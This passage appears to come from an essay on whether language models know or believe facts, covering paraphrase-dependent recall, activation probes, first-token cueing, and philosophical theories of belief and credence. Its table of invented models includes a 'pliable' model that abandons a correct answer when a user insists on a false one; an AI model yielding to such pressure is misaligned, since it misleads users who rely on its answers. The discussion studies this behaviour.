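More varied guessing can't explain these gains. It would raise the chance that at least one of eight answers is right, but it would not make nearly all of them right, and models designed for thinking improved on both measures. Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more weights are not designed for thinking. When prompted to reason step by step, they gave at least one correct answer more often but were consistently correct less often. Most Qwen-3 models also became less consistent on SimpleQA when they reasoned, perhaps because they had few stored facts to retrieve.

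Thinking helps on the WikiProfile questions even though none of them requires a chain of deductions. Each sentence a model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next token. A few lines about the history of Love and Money therefore change the input much as a longer question would, and may bring it closer to the text in which the fact appeared. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found that, on simple factual questions, reasoning brings out correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. They also found that a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to end with a false answer.

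*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that the models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Reinforcement learning improved their access to stored facts. Which facts a model can access therefore depends on the question, the text it writes before answering, and how its developers trained it to use that text.

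### Correct answers that a model never gives

Researchers can also look for stored information without relying on a model's answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how well a model separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Let S(q, a) be a score for answer a to question q. Their measure is

K_q = share of pairs (correct answer, incorrect answer) in which the correct answer has the higher score.

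A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. The full definition averages K_q over all paraphrases of a question, but the experiments used one phrasing per question to save resources. The results therefore show that models hold information that one phrasing failed to bring out, but they don't show whether another phrasing would have succeeded.

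The team compared scores from the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe, a small separate model trained to predict from the language model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The output probabilities included the probability of generating the answer and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The probe was trained on questions about other facts, so it could not have memorized the test answers.

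The team tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated the full answer, "Volvo Buses". There were two correct and four incorrect candidates, which made eight pairs to rank. Ranking by generation probability put three pairs in the right order, ranking by the probability of "True" put five, and ranking by the probe's score put all eight. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a score of only 0.465, below the 0.5 needed to rate it more likely right than wrong.

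The probe beat every score based on output probabilities for all three models and all four types of fact. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than the best alternative's. The advantage was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. For 7.2 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

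Some of these cases could be luck. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56 percent of the questions, so the probe put the missing correct answer first in about one in eight of those. A random ordering would do equally well if each question had seven wrong candidates. Most obscure questions probably had many more, but the Volvo question had only four. The average advantage in K is more reliable evidence, because chance alone would not favor the probe across thousands of pairs. It shows that the activations carry information about the right answer that the model does not fully use in its outputs.

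### Giving the model the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a much smaller intervention. They started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue with greedy decoding. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion weights, on three sets of English factual questions. Their main results exclude single-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

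The cue, the first token of the correct answer, corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40 to 50 percent in all but the three weakest models. Without it, Llama-3.1 8B answered 4,628 of 12,253 questions wrongly. The cue corrected 46.3 percent of these errors but made 5.5 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. It worked best when the model had already ranked the correct first token near the top. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

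This effect depends on which text starts the reply. Starting with a random token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. For Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points, and a neutral opening such as "my answer is" made almost no difference.

A correct first token still reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues tried to separate information in the cue from information in the model by pairing questions that called for the same type of answer, such as two places. They had the model answer each question once from its own correct first token and once from its partner's, so every token was the right start for one question and the wrong start for another. The main comparison was limited to starts that the model had given similar probabilities,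 and to questions where the right start was not among the model's leading candidates.

If the cue worked only as a hint, a model should continue right and wrong starts with equal confidence. The four models tested this way continued the right start more confidently on 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A model could get this result by favoring the right start on a fifth to a third of questions and favoring either start at random on the rest. The difference is real, but the models did not reliably recognize the right start, and they readily followed wrong ones. Llama-3.1 8B changed its original answer on 74 percent of questions after a right start and 78 percent after a wrong one.

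Sok and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1 8B sixteen attempts to reason its way to an answer without a cue. At least one attempt succeeded for 77 percent of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59 percent of all the model's errors. They take such success as a sign of encoded knowledge and attribute this standard to Calderon and colleagues, but Calderon and colleagues did not allow thinking in their encoding test. A single success in sixteen could also come from inference or a guess. Still, the overlap suggests that the cue often leads to answers the model can sometimes reach without it.

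### Information for one purpose and not another

Philosophers have noticed that people, too, can have information without being able to use it. Murez (2021) explains in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* that, on the fragmentation view, a mind keeps its information in separate compartments rather than in one store it can consult for every purpose. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the view in the 1980s, partly to explain how people can hold inconsistent beliefs or miss obvious consequences of what they believe. In an example adapted from Lewis, a man behaves as though a London street runs east to west when he arrives on foot, and north to south when he arrives by train.

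*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) compares two telephone books with the same listings, one sorted by name and the other by number. Only the second lets a reader quickly find out whose number is 545-3899. Human memory can work the same way. In another of the paper's examples, Jack struggles when asked who lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H.

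Elga and Rayo's best-known example is a word puzzle. Someone asks an English speaker whether any English word ends in "mt", and she can't think of one. She has known for years that "dreamt" is an English word and how to spell it, so she already has enough information to solve the puzzle. If a friend says that "dreamt" ends in "mt", she confirms it immediately and may feel that she knew it already. Elga and Rayo's explanation is that the information was accessible for checking a word that someone else supplied but not for searching for one. When she solves the puzzle, it becomes accessible for searching too. Other philosophers think that she also learns something new at that moment, which Elga and Rayo doubt.

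They conclude that a single list of a person's beliefs can't predict what that person will do. Jack can give Beatrice Ogden's apartment number, 23-H, but can't name the occupant of 23-H. A list that includes "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" wrongly predicts that he can do both, and a list without it wrongly predicts that he can do neither. They replace the list with an access table, in which each row gives a condition, such as a type of question, and the information available under it. They use "information" to include falsehoods. A witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but helps an artist draw a fat, beardless man has a different description in each row. Calling her confused is true but incomplete, because a second witness with the two descriptions swapped would be just as confused but would behave differently.

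### The ten phrasings as an access table

The Solvang model's replies fit into such a table, and their wording happens to allow some grouping.

| Type of question | Phrasings | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence with "born" or "birthplace" | 6 | Solvang came from Ribe |
| Question with the noun "birth" | 2 | Solvang came from Kolding |
| Command with the noun "birth" | 1 | None |
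| Name, colon, then "born in what town?" | 1 | None |

The rows with no information resemble Jack's groan at the question about 23-H, and the row with Kolding resembles the witness's second description.

Ten rows, one for each phrasing, would fit the replies just as well, but they would only repeat the test results without explaining them. Elga and Rayo ask for conditions fine enough to capture as much of the subject's behavior as possible and coarse enough to describe it systematically. The four rows above meet that demand only if they also hold for new phrasings. They predict that the model will answer "Kolding" when asked "Where did the birth of Henrik Solvang occur?" If it answers "Ribe", the grouping was probably an accident of the ten examples, which is a risk whenever someone looks for a pattern after seeing the results.

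Some evidence suggests that real models follow broader patterns. Heinzerling and Inui found that recall fell as the model's internal representation of a question moved away from its representation of the sentence it had memorized. Being close to the training text could therefore serve as one condition, and being far from it as another. The encoding tests on WikiProfile use the same idea by putting the original article before the question.

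Jack and the puzzled English speaker differ from the Solvang model because the questions they can answer are not paraphrases of the ones they can't. One question gives Jack a name and the other gives him an apartment number. The puzzle asks for a word, and the friend's remark supplies it. All ten questions about Solvang provide the same name and ask for the same town. Reversed questions and multiple-choice tests are close parallels to the philosophers' cases, but changing "born" to "birth" is a much smaller change than any in their examples. A person who could answer the question with one wording and not the other would seem strange, and her friends might suspect that she had misunderstood the one she couldn't answer.

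An access table doesn't settle which facts the subject knows or believes. Elga and Rayo report that Lewis tentatively accepted a generous rule for knowledge, on which a person knows something if any one of her compartments knows it. On that rule, the Solvang model would know that Solvang came from Ribe if the first row counts as a compartment that knows, but that is the point in dispute. A parallel rule for belief would make the model believe both that Solvang came from Ribe and that he came from Kolding. Elga and Rayo deny that access under one condition is enough for belief. They would ascribe a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behavior that people associate with it. This standard is part of the wider dispute over whether beliefs are patterns of dispositions or stored representations.

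### From encoded to known

Information in a model's weights can't be enough for knowledge, however reliably someone could extract it. A printed dictionary of Danish engineers might record that Solvang was born in Ribe, and a reader who looked him up would find it every time, but nobody would conclude that the book knows where he was born.

The model does more than a badly indexed book, since it answers a question in words that the question did not contain. How much more it does depends on the kind of evidence. To get the result that ranks "Volvo Buses" first, the researchers trained a separate probe to read the model's activations, much as a person would search the book. The model gave the answer "Ribe" six times in response to ordinary questions, without a probe.

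The more a cue helps a model answer, the weaker the evidence that the model has stored the fact. A multiple-choice question contains the whole answer, and a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. Supplying the answer's first token gives away part of it. The opening of an article doesn't contain the answer, but a hundred words about a band may narrow the possibilities considerably, even though the WikiProfile team tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. A correct reply shows stored information only if the cue and general knowledge would not have been enough to produce it. By that test, the replies of "Ribe" are strong evidence of encoding, since "born" gives no more help with the town than "birth" does.

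Defenders of the model can answer that human recall depends on cues too. As Sok and colleagues recount, a person with a word on the tip of her tongue often finds it when she hears its first sound, and psychologists have long held that a cue helps more the better it matches the stored memory. People do not normally say that the sound taught her the word. When Jack mutters "I know this" while struggling with the question about 23-H, most listeners would believe him. If needing the right cue ruled out knowledge, people would know much less than they think.

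This defense shows that a failure of access does not always rule out knowledge. It works better for the two "I don't know" replies than for the two "Kolding" replies. Jack can tell that something is missing, and a person with a word on the tip of her tongue can often report its meaning or first letter, which gives her some way to reject a wrong suggestion. The models in the cueing experiment usually continued from a wrong start, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers wrote that start into the reply instead of offering it as a suggestion that the model could reject.

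The model answered "Kolding" twice without any such interference, so it is in the same position as the witness, who describes two different men with equal confidence. Even if the culprit did have a thin, bearded face, few people would say she knew it unless they had a reason to treat the drawing as a slip and the lineup as her real view.

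## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists about belief hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. On their account, anyone who knew how the witness would respond in every situation would know everything about what she believes. They therefore reject the question of whether the lineup or the drawing shows her real view, because it assumes that she has a view behind them both.

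A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt in a jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Similarly, a sleeping historian believes that Solvang came from Ribe partly because she would say so if someone woke her and asked.

### From thin ice to beer in the fridge

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle described belief along these lines in 1949. For Ryle, to believe that the ice is dangerously thin is to be prone to tell yourself and others that it is thin, object when someone denies it and draw conclusions from it. It is also to be prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters.

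Many readers took Ryle for a behaviorist who wanted to replace talk of minds with talk of outward behavior. Critics objected that no belief has a fixed effect on behavior, because the effect depends on what else the person believes and wants. *Why Beliefs Are Not Dispositional Stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) gives the example of Socrates, who drank his cup of hemlock believing it held enough to kill him.

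Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, keeps Ryle's idea but doesn't try to eliminate talk of minds, so he can include dispositions that involve desires, other beliefs and conscious experience. His account relies on stereotypes, the clusters of properties that people tend to associate with a thing. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype for a belief is a cluster of dispositions, and a person has the belief if she fits that cluster to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.

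Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions are behavioral, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. He calls the rest phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer. Someone who believes that Solvang was born in Ribe would likewise say so when asked, look for his baptism in the Ribe church records, conclude that he was born in Denmark, and be surprised by a plaque in Kolding marking his birthplace.

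A person can believe something without having every disposition in the cluster, but no single disposition is enough. The more of them she has, and the more central they are, the more apt it is to say that she believes it. So neither a correct nor an incorrect answer under one phrasing can settle whether a language model believes a fact.

How closely a person's dispositions must fit the pattern for a belief depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has memorized that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether they were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. "She believes it" is a fair description if the topic is her score on a quiz about dates but a poor one if the topic is her grasp of history, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases.

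### Failures that do not count

All these dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any, because he is stingy. He may also stay silent because he doesn't speak the visitor's language, he has blacked out, or a bomb will go off if he talks. Schwitzgebel says such circumstances excuse the failure, so it doesn't count against the belief at all. But if Joe denies having beer when he understands the question, isn't lying and is under no outside pressure, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realize the beer is there.

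Some excuses are only partial. If Joe's fridge is full of Budweiser but he thinks Budweiser isn't a type of beer, it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge. Distraction and poor reasoning can make it just as unclear what someone believes.

An excused failure usually stays within a narrow range of circumstances. Once the bomb is gone, Joe acts like a believer in every way. His unexplained denial suggests that he will depart from the stereotype in other situations too, perhaps by going out to buy beer. Schwitzgebel doubts that this difference, or anything else, provides a strict rule. People have to judge how widely the failure extends and how much those circumstances matter to them.

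Misunderstanding the question is a standard excuse for a wrong answer, and a tester can check whether it applies to the Solvang model. She can use the seventh phrasing to ask about other people, ideally equally obscure ones whose birthplaces the model states reliably under other phrasings. If the model gets all of them wrong, the problem is with that phrasing, and the Solvang error shows little about what the model believes about Solvang. If it gets them right, it can handle the phrasing, and "Kolding" needs another explanation. Misunderstanding is already a weak excuse for "Kolding", because the model answered with a town and so had apparently recognized what kind of answer was needed.

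The two "I don't know" replies are easier to excuse. Joe might say the same to keep his beer, and a model might say it because its developers trained it to abstain when an answer is doubtful. Such an abstention is compatible with a tendency to favor Ribe, though it suggests that the tendency is weak.

Strange wording can partly excuse a failure. A tired person who knew the fact might still lose track of one of the contorted paraphrases in Yu and colleagues' experiments. None of the ten Solvang questions is that hard, and a fluent English speaker would easily understand "Give the town of Henrik Solvang's birth".

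A defender of the model could argue that normal conditions differ between kinds of believers, and that unfamiliar wording affects a model as loud noise affects a person. This excuse is reasonable only if someone can specify the troublesome wordings without first looking at the answers. Otherwise, every wrong answer could be blamed on its wording, and no set of answers could show that the model lacked the belief. People can tell when a room is noisy and wait for quiet, but every question has some wording, and a user can't tell beforehand which wording will cause trouble.

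### Between believing and not believing

Some people have only some of the dispositions in the stereotype for a belief, and nothing excuses the absence of the others. Schwitzgebel calls their state in-between belief, because it is not quite right to say that they believe the claim or to say that they don't.

Ellen studied Spanish for four years and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But when she speaks, she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun for a male anarchist. Geraldine sincerely tells a friend that her teenage son doesn't smoke marijuana. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she accuses him of smoking it and doesn't believe his denials. Schwitzgebel thinks that someone could know everything about these two women and still have no yes-or-no answer to whether they believe what they said.

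Forgetting produces similar cases. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel describes a student who learns that the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated a rival named Gaozi in passage 6A1 of the *Mengzi*. Over the following decades she gradually forgets the rival's name, the content of the debate and its place in the book, and she can recall the rest in fewer and fewer situations. She clearly believed it as a student and may clearly not believe it in old age, but no particular day marks the change. Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper gives a shorter example, his old telephone number in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily, then it took effort, and by the time of writing he needed a prompt. He expected that he would later only be able to pick it out from a list.

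These cases differ from ordinary uncertainty, in which someone who is 60 percent sure who will win an election hesitates whenever the subject comes up. Geraldine is confident of one thing at lunch and of the opposite late at night. Schwitzgebel could be very confident about a half-forgotten number after one prompt and have no idea what it is after another.

Some mixtures of dispositions seem less strange because they are common. For example, many people can say whether a suggested surname is an old classmate's but can't recall the name themselves. Mixtures that fit no familiar pattern are more puzzling, and Schwitzgebel says we would have to call the most extreme ones insanity. Part of the reason is that the stereotypes also express how people think a person ought to reason. Ellen would correct herself if someone reminded her of "anarquista".

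### What the Solvang model is disposed to do

The ten replies cover only a small part of the stereotype for believing that Solvang was born in Ribe.

| Disposition | Evidence from the ten replies |
|---|---|
| Says "Ribe" when someone asks for his birthplace | Present under six phrasings, missing under four |
| Corrects a user who says that he was born in Kolding | None |
| Draws conclusions from the fact, such as that he was born in Denmark | None |
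| Keeps to "Ribe" through a long conversation | None |
| Feels surprised on reading that he was born elsewhere | None, and replies alone could hardly provide any |

The tester has in effect examined one disposition ten times. Testing others could change the verdict in either direction. If the model corrected users who said "Kolding" and sent a family historian to the Ribe archives, its four failures would look like exceptions to an otherwise strong pattern. If it readily agreed that he came from Kolding and included him in a list of the town's famous natives, the six correct answers would count for much less.

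On the evidence in the table, the model is an in-between case that fits the stereotype for believing "Ribe" better than the one for believing "Kolding". Its accuracy of six in ten does not measure how well it fits, because the score depends on which phrasings the tester chose. Five more questions with the noun "birth" might have lowered the score without any change in the model. Common phrasings also deserve more weight than rare ones, because a question like "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?" is more central to the stereotype than "Henrik Solvang's town of birth is what?"

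None of the human cases matches the model closely. Its abstentions resemble partial forgetting, but a prompt helps a forgetful person by supplying part of the answer or a reminder of it, and no phrasing in the set does that. The conflict between "Ribe" and "Kolding" resembles Geraldine's, but she has an obvious motive for denying what she suspects. The model's behavior would be easier to understand if its errors really did depend on the noun "birth", though what people forget or deceive themselves about does not depend on such a difference in wording.

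The account also distinguishes the Solvang model from a model that answers at random but has the same expected score. The random model has a moderate tendency to say "Ribe" however the question is worded, much like a person who is unsure. The Solvang model behaves more like Geraldine.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel later named his approach superficialism, because it makes belief depend on relatively observable facts and not on the structures that produce them. *Superficialism About Belief* defends the approach by comparing beliefs with personality traits. Being an extravert consists in being outgoing, whatever brain structure causes it, so a creature with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted. He argues that people care what a friend believes because they care what she would do, feel and infer, and that they care about her inner structure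 only so far as it supports those things.

For robots and language models, he introduces a concept that leaves consciousness aside, which he writes as "belief*". A model believes* a claim if it meets conditions such as these:

- It consistently states the claim when someone asks about it directly.
- It frequently states the claim when the claim bears on something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the claim or says that it doesn't know, and rarely denies what obviously follows from it.
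- It commonly draws obvious conclusions from the claim when they matter to its answer.
- It keeps these tendencies unless someone presents new evidence.

The Solvang model does badly on direct questions, since it states the fact in only six of its ten replies. It also does badly on denials and professed ignorance, since each of the other four replies is one or the other. The ten questions don't test the remaining conditions. Schwitzgebel allows that a fit need only be good enough for the purpose at hand, so someone predicting the model's answers to the most common phrasings could still say that it believes* Solvang came from Ribe, but someone predicting its answers to all ten questions could not.

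None of the dispositional account's conditions requires the claim to be true. A model that answered "Kolding" all ten times, and reasoned accordingly, would believe* that Solvang was born in Kolding. The account does require coherence, both between answers to paraphrases and between an answer and its consequences.

In November 2023, Schwitzgebel denied that OpenAI's GPT-4 believed* the true claim that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. He thought that GPT-4 might believe* that Paris is the capital of France. GPT-4 resisted his suggestion that the capital was Nice, and it used the fact to recommend destinations to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital.

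Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the cobalt question in March 2025 and got an incoherent reply. The model first named iron and gave it the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and ended by naming cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favored waffles over eggs, sometimes the reverse, and sometimes neither. Schwitzgebel concludes that the models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, though their answers were very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these conclusions may not hold for current ones.

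His examples don't isolate the effect of wording, because random sampling could also have produced the contradictions. They do show what he sees as the practical difficulty, which is finding where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins. Faghih and colleagues' results give a rough idea of where that boundary lies for GPT-4.1. The SimpleQA facts it stated correctly under every phrasing are candidates for belief*, while the roughly equal number it stated correctly under only some are wobbly by this standard. If it gave the same wrong answer to a question every time, it may also have false beliefs*.

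### Whether belief requires experience

Dispositionalism is narrow if it counts only behavior and inner changes definable through behavior, and wide if it also counts conscious experience. Belief* is a narrow notion, and David Chalmers's "quasi-belief" serves a similar purpose. Schwitzgebel's own account of belief, which he calls liberal dispositionalism, is wide.

On the narrow view, a model that named Ribe under every phrasing, drew the right conclusions and stood by its answer would clearly be a believer. On Schwitzgebel's wide view, a model with no experiences could be at best an in-between believer, however consistent it was, because experiences are an important part of the stereotype. If the Solvang model has no experiences, it would fall short on the wide view both for that reason and because its answers depend on phrasing, and better training on paraphrases could fix only the dependence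 on phrasing.

Schwitzgebel includes experience in the pattern because people want to know what someone inwardly thinks and feels, as well as what she will do. He imagines a person who secretly delights in the sight of plaid dungarees but behaves in every way as if she found them hideous. Most people would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. Intuitions are less clear about a being that behaves normally but feels nothing.

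He reports that most scientists and most of the public think AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious, and he expects that agreement to break down without a new one replacing it. He also says he has no strong objection to a purely behavioral account. The 2025 paper *Deflating Deflationism* treats belief as less demanding than consciousness. It argues that the way people ordinarily talk gives some, though not conclusive, reason to credit models with knowledge and beliefs, while claims about consciousness call for more caution.

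Narrow views also differ on which behavior counts. If belief requires bodily action in a shared world, a model that only produces text cannot believe anything, but a robot might. Schwitzgebel's example is a nursing robot that rolls to the drawer where it last saw a patient's pills, after someone has moved them. People will naturally say it thinks the pills are still in the drawer. The requirement seems harder to justify for a belief about Solvang's birthplace, since even a historian who believes he came from Ribe expresses that belief mostly in words.

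### A representation behind the pattern

According to representationalists, a belief is an inner state that causes the dispositions, and the dispositions are evidence for it. A person believes that Solvang came from Ribe if her mind holds a representation with that content and uses it in the right way. She may therefore have a definite belief even if her answers are patchy.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against Dispositionalism*, accuse Schwitzgebel of ignoring the difference between failing to store a representation and failing to access it. Moore and Botterill apply the distinction to remembering the name of an old university friend, Konstantin. Years later you may need a multiple-choice list to recall it, but they argue that recalling it with the list shows that the name is still in your memory. By the same reasoning, the Solvang model could have "Ribe" stored throughout but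 fail to access it under four phrasings.

The Solvang model may have answered "Kolding" because it had stored both towns. It would then hold two contradictory beliefs, according to the version of the fragmentation view that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept. But "Kolding" could also be a guess that the model makes when it fails to retrieve "Ribe". If the model also answered "Kolding" when asked about other obscure Danes in the seventh phrasing, a guess would be the better explanation. A dispositionalist would welcome this test too, but would treat the result as more detail about the pattern of dispositions, not as the discovery of a hidden belief.

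Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a card-sorting experiment. People sorted faster and with fewer errors when told to make a pile of spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards. They argue that this happens because people represent the task in the form the instruction gave it, and negations take extra work. A dispositionalist can report that the two groups behave differently but can't explain why.

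This is a fair criticism of dispositionalism as an explanation of behavior. The stereotype for a belief doesn't explain why the noun "birth" leads a model to "Kolding". Explaining that requires studying the model's activations and training text. But Schwitzgebel accepts that something inside the believer produces the pattern, and that it may well involve representations. He denies only that this internal cause is what makes it true that she believes. The card experiment doesn't settle that dispute, because both sides can accept its explanation of the errors.

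Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that beliefs cause actions, which a disposition can't do alone. A fragile glass, for example, doesn't break until something hits it. If an inner representation causes the action, they say, then that representation should be called the belief. Schwitzgebel replies that people correctly say a glass broke because it was fragile, so "she went to the fridge because she believed there was beer" need not refer to an inner cause.

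Schwitzgebel also argues that searching for the exact inner cause of an action raises questions that have no answers. In his 2023 defense of dispositionalism, which appeared in a 2026 collection, he calls one of these the Problem of Causal Specification. Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer. The representation that caused this might have been that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, or that there are at least three bottles in the door. Nine such details with ten possible values each would give a billion candidates, and Schwitzgebel finds it absurd to suppose that exactly one of them, or exactly 37, caused her to get up.

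A related problem concerns beliefs that follow trivially from others. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than 127, though she has probably never thought about it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that whether she has stored the second claim is an empirical question, since she should usually take longer to judge a claim she has to infer. Their reply shows that experiments can distinguish stored claims from inferred ones, but not that people ordinarily call only the stored ones beliefs.

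The fading memory of Mengzi is Schwitzgebel's best case against the appeal to storage. A representationalist can say that the representation survives while retrieval gets worse. Schwitzgebel replies that, unless memory never loses anything, the representation must disappear at some moment, and he asks when. He also thinks it implausible that someone who sincerely says they don't know the passage, and can hardly ever recall it, still believes it because a trace remains. The same objection applies to the facts that GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall even with thinking. It has less force for Solvang's birthplace, which the model states under most phrasings.

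Moore and Botterill distinguish having a representation from believing something as a person, and they accept that it can be vague whether a representation has enough influence to count as a belief. As representationalists, they could therefore agree with Schwitzgebel that the Solvang model is a borderline case and also explain why it is one.

Their more serious objection is that most beliefs have no real stereotype. One person who believes it is 6:30 a.m. goes back to sleep and another runs for a train, depending on what they want. Most people who believe that Napoleon died on St. Helena do nothing about it, except give the right answer if someone asks and they want to help. Moore and Botterill call this a "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism. Schwitzgebel can reply that the stereotype also includes inferences, since anyone with this belief will conclude that Napoleon did not die in Paris.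 Still, Solvang's birthplace and most of the facts in SimpleQA are facts of the same kind. If answering questions makes up most of the stereotype for such a belief, then failing four questions in ten is a large departure from it.

Researchers may have a better chance of settling what lies behind the pattern in language models than in people, because they can read every number inside a model. Schwitzgebel wrote in *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016) that he would abandon his view if science found the particular structure that a person has when she believes, for example, that her daughter is at school. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs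 are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behavior. By that standard, to show that some pattern of activations is the Solvang model's belief about Ribe, a researcher would have to show that it goes with saying "Ribe" and reasoning from it, but the model doesn't say "Ribe" under four of the ten phrasings.

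## Degrees of belief and how firmly a belief is held

A natural compromise is to say that the Solvang model partly believes he was born in Ribe. "Partly" can describe the model's credence, which is its degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, or the share of phrasings under which it answers correctly. It can also describe firmness, which is how much contrary information or pressure the answer survives. In-between belief differs from all three because it depends on how well a whole range of dispositions fits a stereotype.

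Three more invented models show how far the quantities can diverge. A tester asks each one the ten Solvang questions with greedy decoding, and then a user insists that the town was Kolding.

| Model | Probability of "Ribe" | Correct phrasings | After the user insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.99 under six phrasings, 0.01 under four | 6 of 10 | Keeps its answers |
| Lukewarm | 0.6 under all ten | 10 of 10 | Keeps its answers |
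| Pliable | 0.99 under all ten | 10 of 10 | Switches to "Kolding" |

The lukewarm model gets a perfect score because "Ribe" is always its most probable answer, even when the lead is narrow. Its average probability for "Ribe" is almost the same as the uneven model's, which is (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.598. With random sampling, both models would output "Ribe" about six times in ten. The pliable model gives "Ribe" the highest average probability of the three and is the only one to abandon it.

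### Thresholds and stability

The Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, holds that to believe a claim, in the ordinary yes-or-no sense, is to have a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the probabilities in the table are credences, the lukewarm model does not believe that Solvang came from Ribe, even though it gives that answer every time. If the threshold is 0.5, it does. At either threshold, whether the uneven model believes it depends on the phrasing.

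Another problem with thresholds is that someone can believe each of two claims without believing both together. If the threshold is 0.9, a historian with a credence of 0.92 in a claim about Solvang's birthplace and 0.92 in a claim about his year of birth believes each one. But if the claims are independent, her credence that both are right is only about 0.85, which is below the threshold.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a stricter condition in his stability theory of belief. A person believes a claim only if her degree of belief in it stays above the threshold when she supposes any other claim that she does not disbelieve (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*).

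Suppose the historian's threshold is 0.75, and her credence that Solvang was born in Ribe is 0.8, with 0.15 for Kolding and 0.05 for other places. Her belief in Ribe passes the Lockean test. She thinks the chance that his parents lived in Kolding in the year of his birth is one in four if he was born in Ribe, one if he was born in Kolding, and zero if he was born in any other place. Her credence that they lived there is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15, or 0.35, which is too low for belief and too high for disbelief. If she supposes that they did, her credence in Ribe falls to 0.20 / 0.35, or 0.57. Her belief fails Leitgeb's test because supposing something she has not ruled out lowers her credence below the threshold.

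Both theories assume that a believer has one credence in each claim, regardless of its wording. A model that states a fact correctly only under some phrasings may not satisfy that assumption.

### Deriving credence from next-token probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a whole claim. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues try to derive credences from token probabilities using what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. For a claim p, they ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and examine the probability of an affirmative reply.

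The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because a model can also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, which gives as(p), and of all replies that dissent, which gives ds(p). The sum as(p) would still be too low, because a model may avoid the question. Their final definition leaves such replies out:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

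Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Solvang was born in Ribe, and the model gives 48 percent of its probability to replies that affirm it, 12 percent to replies that deny it and 40 percent to replies that evade the question. Leaving out the evasive replies, its credence is 0.48 / 0.60, or 0.8. The researcher can approximate this using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

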